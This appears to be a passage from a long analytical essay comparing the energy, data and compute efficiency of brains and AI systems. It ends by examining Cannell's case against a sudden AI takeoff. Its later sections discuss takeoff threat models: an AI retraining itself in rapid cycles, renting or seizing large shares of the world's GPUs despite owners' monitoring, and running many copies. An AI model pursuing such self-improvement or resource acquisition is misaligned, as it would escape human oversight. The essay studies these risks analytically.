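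Cannell's minimum for wires, 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain, is 3.5 to 35 times below the 3.5 watts the cortex uses for communication. But the top of the range for his synapse minimum is ten times what Levy and Calvert find the cortex uses for computation, and a true minimum can't exceed what the tissue uses. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the two accounts divide communication from computation differently and Cannell's covers the whole brain. Still, like the question about precision, it suggests that the minimum for synapses is lower than Cannell's estimate.

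Levy and Calvert also find that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times the least energy that physics allows. This ratio is larger than Yudkowsky's half a million, and both figures use a thermodynamic baseline that no conventional device comes near.

Eliminating the energy used for computation would save only about 3% of the 3.6 watts, while halving the energy used for communication would save nearly half. A machine that is more energy-efficient than the brain will therefore probably get there by sending fewer signals, sending them over shorter distances or using less energy to send each one.

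### Headroom in conventional chips

Estimates of how much ordinary transistor chips can still improve range from a factor of 3 to 200. *Brain Efficiency* begins with a GPU of 10^10 transistors, half of which switch in each of 10^9 cycles a second. At 1 eV per switch, this GPU would use about 1 watt, while a real GPU in 2021 used on the order of 100 watts. Accounting for the wires around each transistor reduces the gap to a factor of about ten. In a detailed model of the final generation of chips, which Cannell also cites, they are only about three times as energy-efficient as chips from 2021.

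Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu were more optimistic in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all current chips. They added up the energy lost in switching transistors, in charging wires and through current that leaks when a transistor is off. Their central estimate of the maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of the time.

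The low estimates assume that transistors must keep switching at roughly today's voltages. Much of the disagreement is therefore about engineering that nobody has tried at scale. Chips have since achieved little of the improvement that the higher estimate allows. Nvidia's B200 performs only about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100.

Even the larger figure is far below a factor of a million, but it would be enough for chips to overtake the brain on most estimates. Carlsmith's best guess for the brain corresponds to 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J. The limit given by Ho and colleagues is about 90 times higher, if four-bit operations are precise enough to replace what synapses do. On the highest estimate in Carlsmith's range, 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J, the best possible CMOS chip would only roughly match the brain.

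### Operations and intelligence

Cannell's argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion. A conventional machine that used the same number of signals and similarly precise multiplications, in a similar layout, probably couldn't be anywhere near a million times more energy-efficient than the brain. His factor of ten is much less secure, because it depends on a faulty model of wires and a guess about precision. The argument also covers only this kind of machine, so it doesn't limit how much intelligence other designs could produce per joule.

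The gap between the two is easiest to see in arithmetic. A commenter on the award post estimates that a person takes a couple of minutes to multiply two long decimal numbers, which at 20 watts uses about 2,500 joules. An H100 at its peak rate performs about 10^12 such multiplications per joule. Even if all the person's synapses work close to some physical minimum, the brain is still inefficient at this task because it needs an enormous number of synaptic operations to do it.

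Cannell accepts that brains are inefficient at this sort of sum, which evolution had no reason to prepare them for, but he thinks they do much better at tasks that mattered for survival. People recognise what is in a picture in 0.1 to 1 second. Each stage of processing in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes 10 to 100 steps, and he doubts that any machine could manage with many fewer. Artificial networks trained on natural images also develop early layers much like the first visual area of the cortex, which suggests that this shared solution is a good one.

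This is fair evidence about vision, but it doesn't extend easily to proving theorems or designing chips, which people have done for a few thousand years at most. A computation that takes few steps can also use far more neurons than it needs in each step. *Brain Efficiency* explicitly leaves out the efficiency of the methods that people learn and invent.

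## Learning comparisons: how much experience and computation each needs

A machine could match the brain's operations per joule and still learn much more slowly. How fast a system learns depends on its data efficiency and its compute efficiency, and it can often trade one for the other. For example, under the corrected loss formula, a network with 10 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.13 after training on 200 billion tokens. A network ten times larger reaches the same loss after about 58 billion tokens, using less than a third of the text but nearly three times the computation. Even an infinitely large network would need about 28 billion tokens.

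Comparisons with people also depend on when one starts counting experience. A network with random initial parameters learns a game from scratch, while a trained network learning a new game draws on what it has already learned, as an adult does.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

A 13-year-old may have heard about 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Both figures come from *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), which takes the child's total from a 2017 study. At three-quarters of a word per token, Llama 3's training data comes to about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times the child's total. The paper describes the difference as three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures give a difference of five. For Qwen3-Max, trained on 36 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 270,000.

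Much of the extra text covers things no child learns, such as dozens of languages, computer programming and specialist research. The ratio therefore overstates how many more words a model needs than a child to learn the same things.

Children also see, touch and move things, and adults answer and correct them. Cannell estimates that the eyes send the brain about 10 million bits a second, or 10^16 bits by the age of 30. At his figure of 10 bits per token, Llama 3's training text comes to 1.5 × 10^14 bits, so by this count a 30-year-old has had about 70 times as much experience as the model. But an hour spent looking at the same room adds little new information. Sight may help children learn language, though children born blind also learn it from relatively few words.

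### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, held yearly since 2023, tests how much a network can learn from scratch on this amount of text. Entrants train on at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. Since 2025, a network may see at most ten times its track's word limit in total, counting repeats. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that this cap was added because children don't hear the same text dozens of times, and because networks that repeated the text more often scored better in 2024, which favoured teams with more computing power. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists the same limits for the 2026 round.

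BabyLM's rules don't limit FLOP, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, so a team can still do more arithmetic per word. The challenge therefore tests data efficiency much more than compute efficiency.

BabyLM networks do best at grammar. BLiMP, the main grammar test, pairs a correct sentence with a slightly different one that breaks a rule. The network passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. In 2025, some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but they scored lower than both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

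The 2026 round shows the same pattern. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the Strict track was 80.75% on 6 May. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) gives results on several tests for the organisers' GPT-2 baseline and a network that learns how to split words into tokens, both trained on 100 million words.

| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 baseline | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
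| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 50% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Properties of concepts (COMPS) | 50% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Keeping track of objects in boxes | 20% | 16.9% | 22.3% |

With present methods, a neural network can learn a good deal of English grammar from 100 million words, but very little about the world. By contrast, a 13-year-old would easily remember what is in each box.

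Progress has also been uneven. None of the Strict entries in 2025 beat the organisers' baselines, which included the winning design from the year before. The best entry scored 58.4 on the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best baseline.

BabyLM has also tried adding feedback and images. In the 2025 interaction track, networks could get feedback from a larger trained model, but they generally scored lower than those in the Strict track. The multimodal track adds captioned pictures, but no entry beat the track's baselines in 2024, and the only 2025 entry did worse than the baselines. The multimodal results are weak evidence about children, because captioned pictures are a poor substitute for bodily experience, and Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the track's design makes the networks harder to train.

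Some entrants use knowledge drawn from text beyond the word limit. In *Qwenfant* (2026), Edman and Fraser scored 11 points above their baseline and led the 2026 multilingual track when they submitted. Part of the gain came from text that a large language model had summarised and translated. Such models typically train on trillions of words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026), so Edman and Fraser's network benefited indirectly from far more text than a child hears.

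### Learning more from the same text

Developers are running short of new text, so they have reason to want better data efficiency. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how far unlimited computation could make up for limited text. They trained networks from scratch on 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. With the usual methods, making more passes over the text or enlarging the network eventually raised the loss on new text, because the network fitted its training text too closely.

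Much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, prevented this. The best value for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. Kim and colleagues also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). Different networks seem to learn different patterns from the same text.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Gain in data efficiency |
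|---|---|---|
| Usual method, tuned | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, network of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited ensemble of unlimited networks | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last column gives how much more text the usual method would need to reach the same loss. The two lower rows are extrapolations. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each and was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the usual method.

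Training took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP if each of the five networks made 16 passes over the text, as the paper's rule of thumb suggests. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a single network with 10 million parameters would use 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP on the same text, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. A fivefold gain is also small given that Llama 3 learned from 110,000 times as many words as a child does.

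The gains can be larger when a network has prior training. Kim and colleagues started from a trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three maths tests. The same starting model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%, so the ensemble did slightly better with about an eighteenth of the new text.

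It isn't clear whether these methods would help as much with far more text. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that the gain will persist. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that repeating text helps less as the amount of text grows. They trained networks of 14 to 600 million parameters and estimated how many fresh tokens the repeated ones were worth. In their formula, *D* tokens repeated without limit are worth at most *D*(1 + *R*) fresh tokens, where

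*R* = e^10.93 × (*D*/*N*)^−0.42 × *N*^−0.41.

The powers of *N* almost cancel, so *R* depends almost entirely on the amount of text. *R* is about 22 for 200 million tokens and 4 for 12 billion. If the trend held for Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, 500 times the largest amount of fresh text tested, *R* would be about 0.2, and repetition could add at most a fifth to the value of the text. These figures compare repetition with a single pass, whereas Kim and colleagues' baseline already repeats its text. Ensembles may also keep helping after more repetition no longer does. Still, the formula suggests that repetition helps most when a learner has about as much text as a child does, and hardly at all when it has as much as a leading model.

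Another option is to rewrite the text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrite each document 32 times. Training on the originals and the rewrites together worked as well as training on 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this to 1.64 times, and inserting written-out reasoning between a document's parts raised it to 1.80. The network trained on the rewrites started from scratch, but the Llama model had already trained on a huge amount of text, so some of the gain may come from that earlier training. The researchers expect the methods to work without such help given enough text and computation.

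### Games and unfamiliar environments

Games make it easier to compare people and machines on the same task. The 2025 essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* compares human players with DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league in the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. For a human professional, the essay uses a deliberately high estimate of 23 years of practice, which assumes 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. It concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. If a professional needs 10,000 hours, the ratio is about 50,000.

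A program can generate such experience by itself, so AlphaStar's inefficiency used up computation rather than scarce data. Later systems needed much less experience. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, which learned Atari video games from scratch with about two hours of play per game. Its median score was 109% of the score of human testers with a similar amount of practice. EfficientZero learned to predict how each game would respond and used those predictions to plan ahead, which let it replace some real play with computation. The human testers had the advantage of already knowing what a ball, a wall or a ladder was.

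General-purpose AI models now face a test in which both sides can use their prior learning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The games use no words and come with no instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. For each level a model completes,

score = (human actions / model's actions)².

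A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. A small bonus for beating the human baseline on some levels can offset slower performance on others. Later levels count more toward the score.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them solved. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them. The baseline for each level is roughly the middle result among the people who completed it.

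When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions, so even a level completed just within that limit earns about 4%. Opus 4.6 therefore completed almost no levels beyond the easiest. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). If it completed every level with equal efficiency, it took about 1.26 times as many actions as people. It could instead have used fewer actions than that on most levels and failed the rest.

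That result used the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. How a model handles its record of earlier moves evidently greatly affects how well it learns.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but the scoring doesn't penalize a model for how long it thinks between actions. A high score is therefore evidence of data efficiency but not of compute efficiency. Testing one leading model on the full evaluation set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A person who spent the intended maximum of 20 minutes on each of the 135 games would finish in 45 hours.

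Some of the rise since March may also come from practice on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with earlier ARC tests. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning although its instructions didn't mention it. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the published ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out.

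### Computation and energy over a lifetime

In a billion seconds, or about 32 years, a brain does the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP at Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s. The largest published estimate of an AI model's training compute, from the research group Epoch AI, is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

| Estimate for the brain | Computation in a billion seconds | Grok 4's training, in human lifetimes |
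|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | 50,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 500 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | 5 |

Grok 4 used more computation than a person on every estimate in this range. But the amount a person uses isn't large for a data centre. At the speed reached in *Deep Ignorance*, 1,000 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in three weeks, and 100,000 would perform 10^26 in the same time. Engineers would already have enough computation to make a machine learn as a person does if they knew how, unless the brain performs far more computation than Carlsmith's range allows.

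Brains seem to use much more computation than language models for each word they learn from. If a child's brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 13 years, or 4 × 10^15 for each of the 100 million words the child hears. Training the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per word, less than a thousandth as much. Most of the child's computation serves other purposes, such as seeing and moving. Still, the comparison fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a learner can learn more from limited text by using more computation.

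At 20 watts, a brain uses 5.6 megawatt-hours over a lifetime of a billion seconds. The 50 gigawatt-hours that Zador and colleagues give for training a leading language model would power a brain for about 9,000 lifetimes. Grok 4 probably used more. At the efficiency of an H100 in training, about 8 × 10^11 FLOP/J, its computation would take about 170 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone, or 31,000 lifetimes. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, two factors multiply to give this ratio: Grok 4 used 500 times as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime, and the chips use about 60 times as much energy per operation.

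But developers can run many copies of a trained model. If they run more than 9,000, the 50 gigawatt-hours used to train it comes to less energy per copy than a brain uses in 32 years.

### Cannell's ranking of brains and AI systems

In 2022, Cannell proposed that the ability of both brains and artificial networks depends mainly on how much computation they use while learning:

ability ∝ operations per step × number of steps.

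This assumes that the learner uses good methods and has enough memory for its data. For most of the brains, he multiplied the number of synapses by 100 steps a second and by the time the animal takes to mature. His table includes these systems:

| System | Operations during learning |
|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet, image recognition | 5 × 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
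| AlphaGo, the board game Go | 5 × 10^20 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, the video game Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3, language | 3 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla, language | 6 × 10^23 |
| Human | 10^25 |

Few people would object to the order of the six animals, but neuron count alone gives the same order: 302 for the worm, about 1 million for the bee, 10 million for the lizard, 1.2 billion for the cat, 2.2 billion for the raven and 86 billion for the human. The ranking is therefore no evidence that learning time matters as well as brain size.

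The long-finned pilot whale, which Cannell discusses but leaves out of the table, is a harder case. By his figures, it has about 2.5 times as many neurons in its cortex as a human and matures about 50% faster. Even if it has only half the learning time, its brain does slightly more computation while growing up than a human's. Cannell suggests that the open ocean offers less to learn and few chances to use tools. That may be right, but then ability depends on the quality of experience, which the formula leaves out.

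The AI systems are difficult to rank by intelligence because each has a narrow range of skills. Nobody can say whether a Go program is more or less intelligent than a cat. Even when two systems do the same job, the amount of training computation doesn't always predict which will do it better. Chinchilla, for example, clearly beat Gopher on exam questions, though both used about the same amount.

Later models are a better test because Cannell couldn't have chosen them to fit his claim. Grok 4's estimated training computation is 50 times his figure for a human. If ability were proportional to computation, Grok 4 should have been far more capable than people in general. But a later version, Grok 4.20, scored 0.10% in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ordinary people solved at their first attempt.

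Cannell would reply that computation only sets an upper limit on what a system can achieve. His full table also lists the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed the equivalent of 5 × 10^28 operations and learned nothing. He also expected that human-level AI might need new algorithms. This position is reasonable but much weaker than the formula, because it implies that a system with far less computation than a brain probably can't match it, without implying that a system with far more will.

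### Whether evolution did the pretraining

Evolution may have given people a head start on learning. A newborn foal can stand within hours, so it must be born with much of the wiring it needs. On this view, hundreds of millions of years of natural selection did the equivalent of pretraining, and childhood only adjusts the result. Comparing a child's 100 million words with the trillions needed to train a network from scratch would then be unfair.

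The size of the genome limits this argument. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the figures in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it can hold about 6 × 10^9 bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a list of where all 10^14 synapses connect would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. The parameters of Kimi K3 take up almost 2,000 times as much space as the genome. The genome therefore can't contain anything like a trained network's parameters, and certainly not a vocabulary or an encyclopedia.

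But Zador used these figures to argue that innate abilities matter a great deal. In his account, the genome stores compact rules for wiring a brain, and its small size favours rules that work in many situations. Such rules could greatly reduce the amount of experience a child needs. They might direct a baby's attention to faces and voices, for example, or determine how strongly a surprising event changes a synapse.

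Evolution therefore looks more like designing a network and its training method than like pretraining. The code that defines and trains a language model is also tiny compared with the parameters it produces. A better learning method might be equally compact, though finding it could still take a very long search. In a 2020 report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10^41 FLOP. People are far less compute-efficient learners than any AI if this computation is included in the total for a human brain. A comparison that leaves it out should also leave out the decades of research behind a language model.

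### Whether slow learning blocks general intelligence

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* puts the chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2032 at well below 1 in 1,000. It defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little experience, and argues that more computation and data can't make up for slow learning. It cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by the same factor again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Many skills also leave little data to learn from. Therapists, for instance, rarely record their sessions, for privacy reasons. A system that needs thousands of examples will also always be behind when circumstances change.

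The essay also claims that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field, but this has not held up. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions a new quantum physics result from late 2025, produced by an automated system built on such models. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many have proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

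Ord's calculation assumes that learning stays as inefficient as it is now. Training can also make a model learn more efficiently. After training once on an enormous amount of text, a language model can learn some new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite research on one mechanism behind it, circuits that find an earlier example of a pattern and continue it in the same way. These circuits appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the BabyLM organisers found that networks trained on 100 million words couldn't reliably learn in context.

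GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for this reply. According to the essay, AI systems should fail when a situation no longer matches their training data, but Astra worked out the rules and goals of most of the unfamiliar games without needing many more actions than people did. In April 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation still thought that models reasoned well only in fields where they had enough knowledge and could check their answers exactly. Astra's scores make that limit less certain, though a game does signal when a level is complete.

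In-context learning lasts only as long as the model keeps the relevant text available. Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person a few minutes, whereas a trainee therapist improves over hundreds of sessions and remembers them for years. A model could keep notes on its sessions, or its developers could retrain it on them. The maths experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that a trained model can make good use of a small amount of new material, but the small amount in that experiment was 4 billion tokens, or about 3 billion words. This is about 30 times as many words as a child hears in 13 years, and far more than any therapist's case notes contain.

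## Does a sudden takeoff require a large efficiency gap?

Jacob Cannell considers a sudden takeoff possible but unlikely. He argues against an extreme version, in which an AI as capable as one person becomes as capable as human civilisation within days or hours. His 2023 case in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence takes computation, so an AI can become vastly more capable only if its resources, hardware efficiency and software efficiency together rise by several orders of magnitude.
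2. Chips take months or years to make, so nobody can add that much hardware in weeks.
3. Brains are already near the practical frontier and chips are approaching it, so radically better hardware is unlikely to turn up.
4. Evolution and AI researchers have found the same learning methods, so a method several orders of magnitude better is unlikely too.
5. A sudden jump is therefore unlikely.

The third premise is partly an answer to Yudkowsky, who suggests that an AI could bypass chip factories by designing nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule. Cannell replies that living cells are already such machines and are about as efficient as any could be. He argues that a computer made from something similar would resemble a vat of brains and take years to train.

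The first premise assumes that a large gain in ability takes a very large gain in computation. One commenter objected that the same argument would have ruled out the leap from apes to humans. Cannell treats that leap as a one-time gain from language. If he is wrong, a tenfold increase in computation might be enough for another such leap.

### How quickly an AI could retrain itself

Cannell put numbers on the second premise. Each round of self-improvement needs a new training run, so training time limits how quickly one generation can follow another. From Nvidia's revenue, he estimated in 2023 that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, a million of them would perform

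10^6 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 10^26 FLOP per day.

He guessed that training a human-level AI takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. By his figures, a brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second, or 10^23 in a billion seconds. A GPU makes only about 10^12 memory accesses a second, so a single GPU would need 10^11 seconds to match the brain's total if each synaptic operation requires one memory access. In that time the GPU could perform 10^26 FLOP, the top of his range. The lower figures apply if memory is less of a bottleneck.

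Cannell then assumed that each further level of ability takes ten times as much computation as the last. If human level takes 10^26 FLOP, the next level takes 10^27, which a million GPUs could perform in 12 days. If human level takes 10^24, the same GPUs could reach two levels above human in little more than a day. Cannell thought three levels might be possible in a week, but by his figures the third would take another 12 days.

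The world has far more chips now. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports an estimate from Stanford University's AI Index that world AI computing capacity had reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s by early 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a similar figure of more than 15 million. The next table repeats Cannell's calculation with the Stanford figure.

| Size of training run | 1 million GPUs (2023) | 17.1 million H100s (2026) | A tenth of the 2026 stock |
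|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 hours | 10 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 28 hours | 1.6 hours | 16 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 12 days | 16 hours | 7 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 116 days | 7 days | 68 days |

These times assume that every chip runs at its peak rate. Real training runs reach about half of that, and Cannell thought that spreading one run across the whole world might cut the useful computation by a factor of 10 to 100. The last column uses his guess that about a tenth of all GPUs are available to rent. At his 2023 price of roughly a dollar per GPU-hour, renting that tenth for a week would cost nearly $300 million, and such a large order would drive the price up.

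Stealing the computing power would also be difficult. Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Cannell points out that the owners of large systems monitor them closely. But an AI developed inside one of those companies would already be close to a large share of the world's chips.

Cannell's bound is therefore about 17 times weaker than it was in 2023. His guess for human-level training may also be too low, at least for present methods. Training Grok 4 took about five times as much computation as the top of his range, and the model still fell far short of people at unfamiliar games. If reaching human level takes more computation than he guessed, each cycle takes longer. But the same evidence suggests that present methods use computation less efficiently than brains do, which leaves more room for software to improve.

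Cannell calculated the bound for a takeoff without software improvement, in which each new level takes ten times as much physical computation. An AI that found a learning method ten times as efficient could train the next level with the same computation as the last. If each training run took 10^26 FLOP, which is three weeks on 100,000 H100s, three such improvements in a row would take about nine weeks of training.

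An AI might not have to retrain from scratch either. A commenter called Mishka expected AI researchers to make most of their progress by adjusting and combining trained networks, with only occasional large training runs. Cannell agreed with much of this but thought large runs would remain important. GPUs can train a language model on huge amounts of existing text in parallel, but they are much slower at letting a model build up its own experience.

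### Whether power and cost would hold it back

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objected that energy efficiency matters little to a developer who can pay for the energy. In his example, an AI is better than the mathematician John von Neumann at everything and thinks a thousand times faster, and it is hardly less important for using ten thousand times as much energy per computation as he did.

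Cannell's own figures support this objection. He estimated that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 human-level agents on about a megawatt, or a kilowatt each. Power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year per agent, and renting the hardware at commercial rates would bring the total to about $20,000, much less than a researcher's salary. Cannell replied that a surge in demand would raise the price of GPUs until factories caught up, which would reduce the advantage but probably not eliminate it for such valuable work.

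In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell accepted that energy is not a tight constraint on the first human-level AIs. He still thought it would tightly constrain a superintelligence, an AI capable of outthinking humanity, because he expected such an AI to need more computation than all human brains combined. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. At a kilowatt per agent, that would power about 3.5 billion agents, less than half the human population.

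This limits how far a takeoff could go before the world built more power stations, but lack of power wouldn't prevent one from starting. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. At Cannell's rate, that much power would run 30 million human-level agents, far more than the number of people who do AI research, though nobody has the software to do this yet.

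Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where most of this debate took place, also objected that it doesn't matter much how much thinking can be done on 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses. A superintelligence could be as big as a factory and use the output of a whole power station. Another commenter noted that a bird may use fewer calories per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries hundreds of passengers.

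An animal has to feed its brain, and the brain has to be small enough at birth to be delivered, so a design that is close to the best possible for an animal may be far from the best for a computer that can fill a large building and use a gigawatt of power.

Cannell answered that a gigawatt would supply roughly a million GPUs, which would cost over $100 billion. He doubted that the resulting AI could easily overpower humanity, and noted that Nvidia would have had to grow about tenfold to supply the chips. His point about supply is now out of date. A million H100s would be about 6% of the stock in early 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the chips Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone matched 2 million H100s.

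Supply took three years to grow this much, so Cannell's second premise still holds for new chips. But an AI that finds a better algorithm today could run it on far more existing hardware.

Habryka also mentioned that machines can run faster than brains. Cannell replied that a brain-sized network would fill about 1,000 GPUs, which could run about 1,000 copies at human speed. A million GPUs would run a million copies, but none of them would think faster. This argument assumes the network is as large as a brain. A 32-billion-parameter model on one H100 already generates about 50 tokens a second, several times the speed of human speech.

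Even copies of an AI working at human speed could do a lot of research if they divided up the work. The capacity to run them is also growing faster than raw arithmetic capacity. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates, says that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure is a calculated potential, and in a check with Kimi K3, one of Nvidia's newest chips achieved about half the predicted performance.

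### Better algorithms on the same chips

Yudkowsky's scenario relies mainly on algorithms. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he supposed that an AI could make large gains by using its existing computing power better, or by renting more, without waiting for new chip factories. He compared an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the AI could reinvest its gains every hour, the second would grow more than 6,000-fold in a year.

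Cannell pointed out that Yudkowsky himself expected improvements to the code to reach a limit, after which the AI would need nanotechnology to go further. But an AI could become far more capable than people before it reached that limit, so how high the limit is matters more than whether there is one.

The fourth premise is Cannell's reason for thinking the ceiling is low. Evolution developed similar learning circuits in distantly related animals, and researchers then found that neural networks also work best in machines. He thinks evolution and researchers have both converged on an efficient approximation of ideal statistical inference. He also argues that programmers took only a few years to get nearly everything possible out of each new generation of gaming hardware, and that programmers, however clever, could not make a modern game run on a 1970s console.

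This is good evidence that neural networks are the right general approach, but much weaker evidence about how efficient they can be. Kim and colleagues made neural networks several times more data-efficient without changing the general approach. People also learn with neural networks, and they need far fewer words than language models do.

Yudkowsky's favourite example of better software is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell replied that AlphaZero wasn't a more efficient learner, because it used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than a person could in a lifetime. He added that Go is simple enough for a small network to model completely, and that most of a human brain is wasted on it. A commenter objected that AI also beat the best players at Dota 2, a much more complicated video game.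 That answers the point about simplicity, but AI systems have generally needed enormous amounts of practice to master such games.

Another commenter asked why software improvements couldn't produce a difference like the one between Einstein and an average person, whose brains were about the same size and power. Cannell thinks fame exaggerates such differences. He argued that about 100 billion people have ever lived and none seems to have been ten times as able as von Neumann, so human ability must level off. This may well be true of the human design, but it is weak evidence about a design that evolution never tried.

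Cannell also conceded in a footnote that present methods could improve by "perhaps a few OOM" (orders of magnitude). But he thought developers would need much of that improvement just to build a powerful general AI, and he expected most of it to be used up by the time a takeoff could start.

### Which gap leaves room for a jump

The most AI could improve during a sudden takeoff is the gap between the AI that exists when the takeoff begins and the best attainable system. The brain's efficiency affects that gap only indirectly. Even if nothing could learn more efficiently than a brain, a less efficient AI could catch up, and the brain would show that such an improvement is possible.

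Existing AI seems to learn much less efficiently than brains do. Llama 3 needed 110,000 times as many words as a child, and Grok 4 needed as much computation as a human brain does in about 500 lifetimes. These figures measure the gap only roughly, but evidence that brains are efficient is no reason to think it is smaller.

The gap in learning efficiency will have closed by the time AI reaches human level if developers get there by making AI learn as efficiently as a brain, as Cannell expects. If they instead use far more text and computation than a person needs, the gap will still be open when AI can do the work of a human researcher. AI systems could then look for the more efficient learning method themselves.

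So far developers have both improved their methods and expanded training runs to many human lifetimes of computation. If an AI that had needed 500 lifetimes of computation to train found a learning method as good as the brain's, the same training run would provide 500 lifetimes of human-quality learning instead of one. That might not make it 500 times as capable, since returns to extra training diminish, but it would be a large software gain without any new chips.

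### A brain-like learning method

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes how someone might close the efficiency gap all at once. Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent, by which he means able to work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning method, closer to the brain's.

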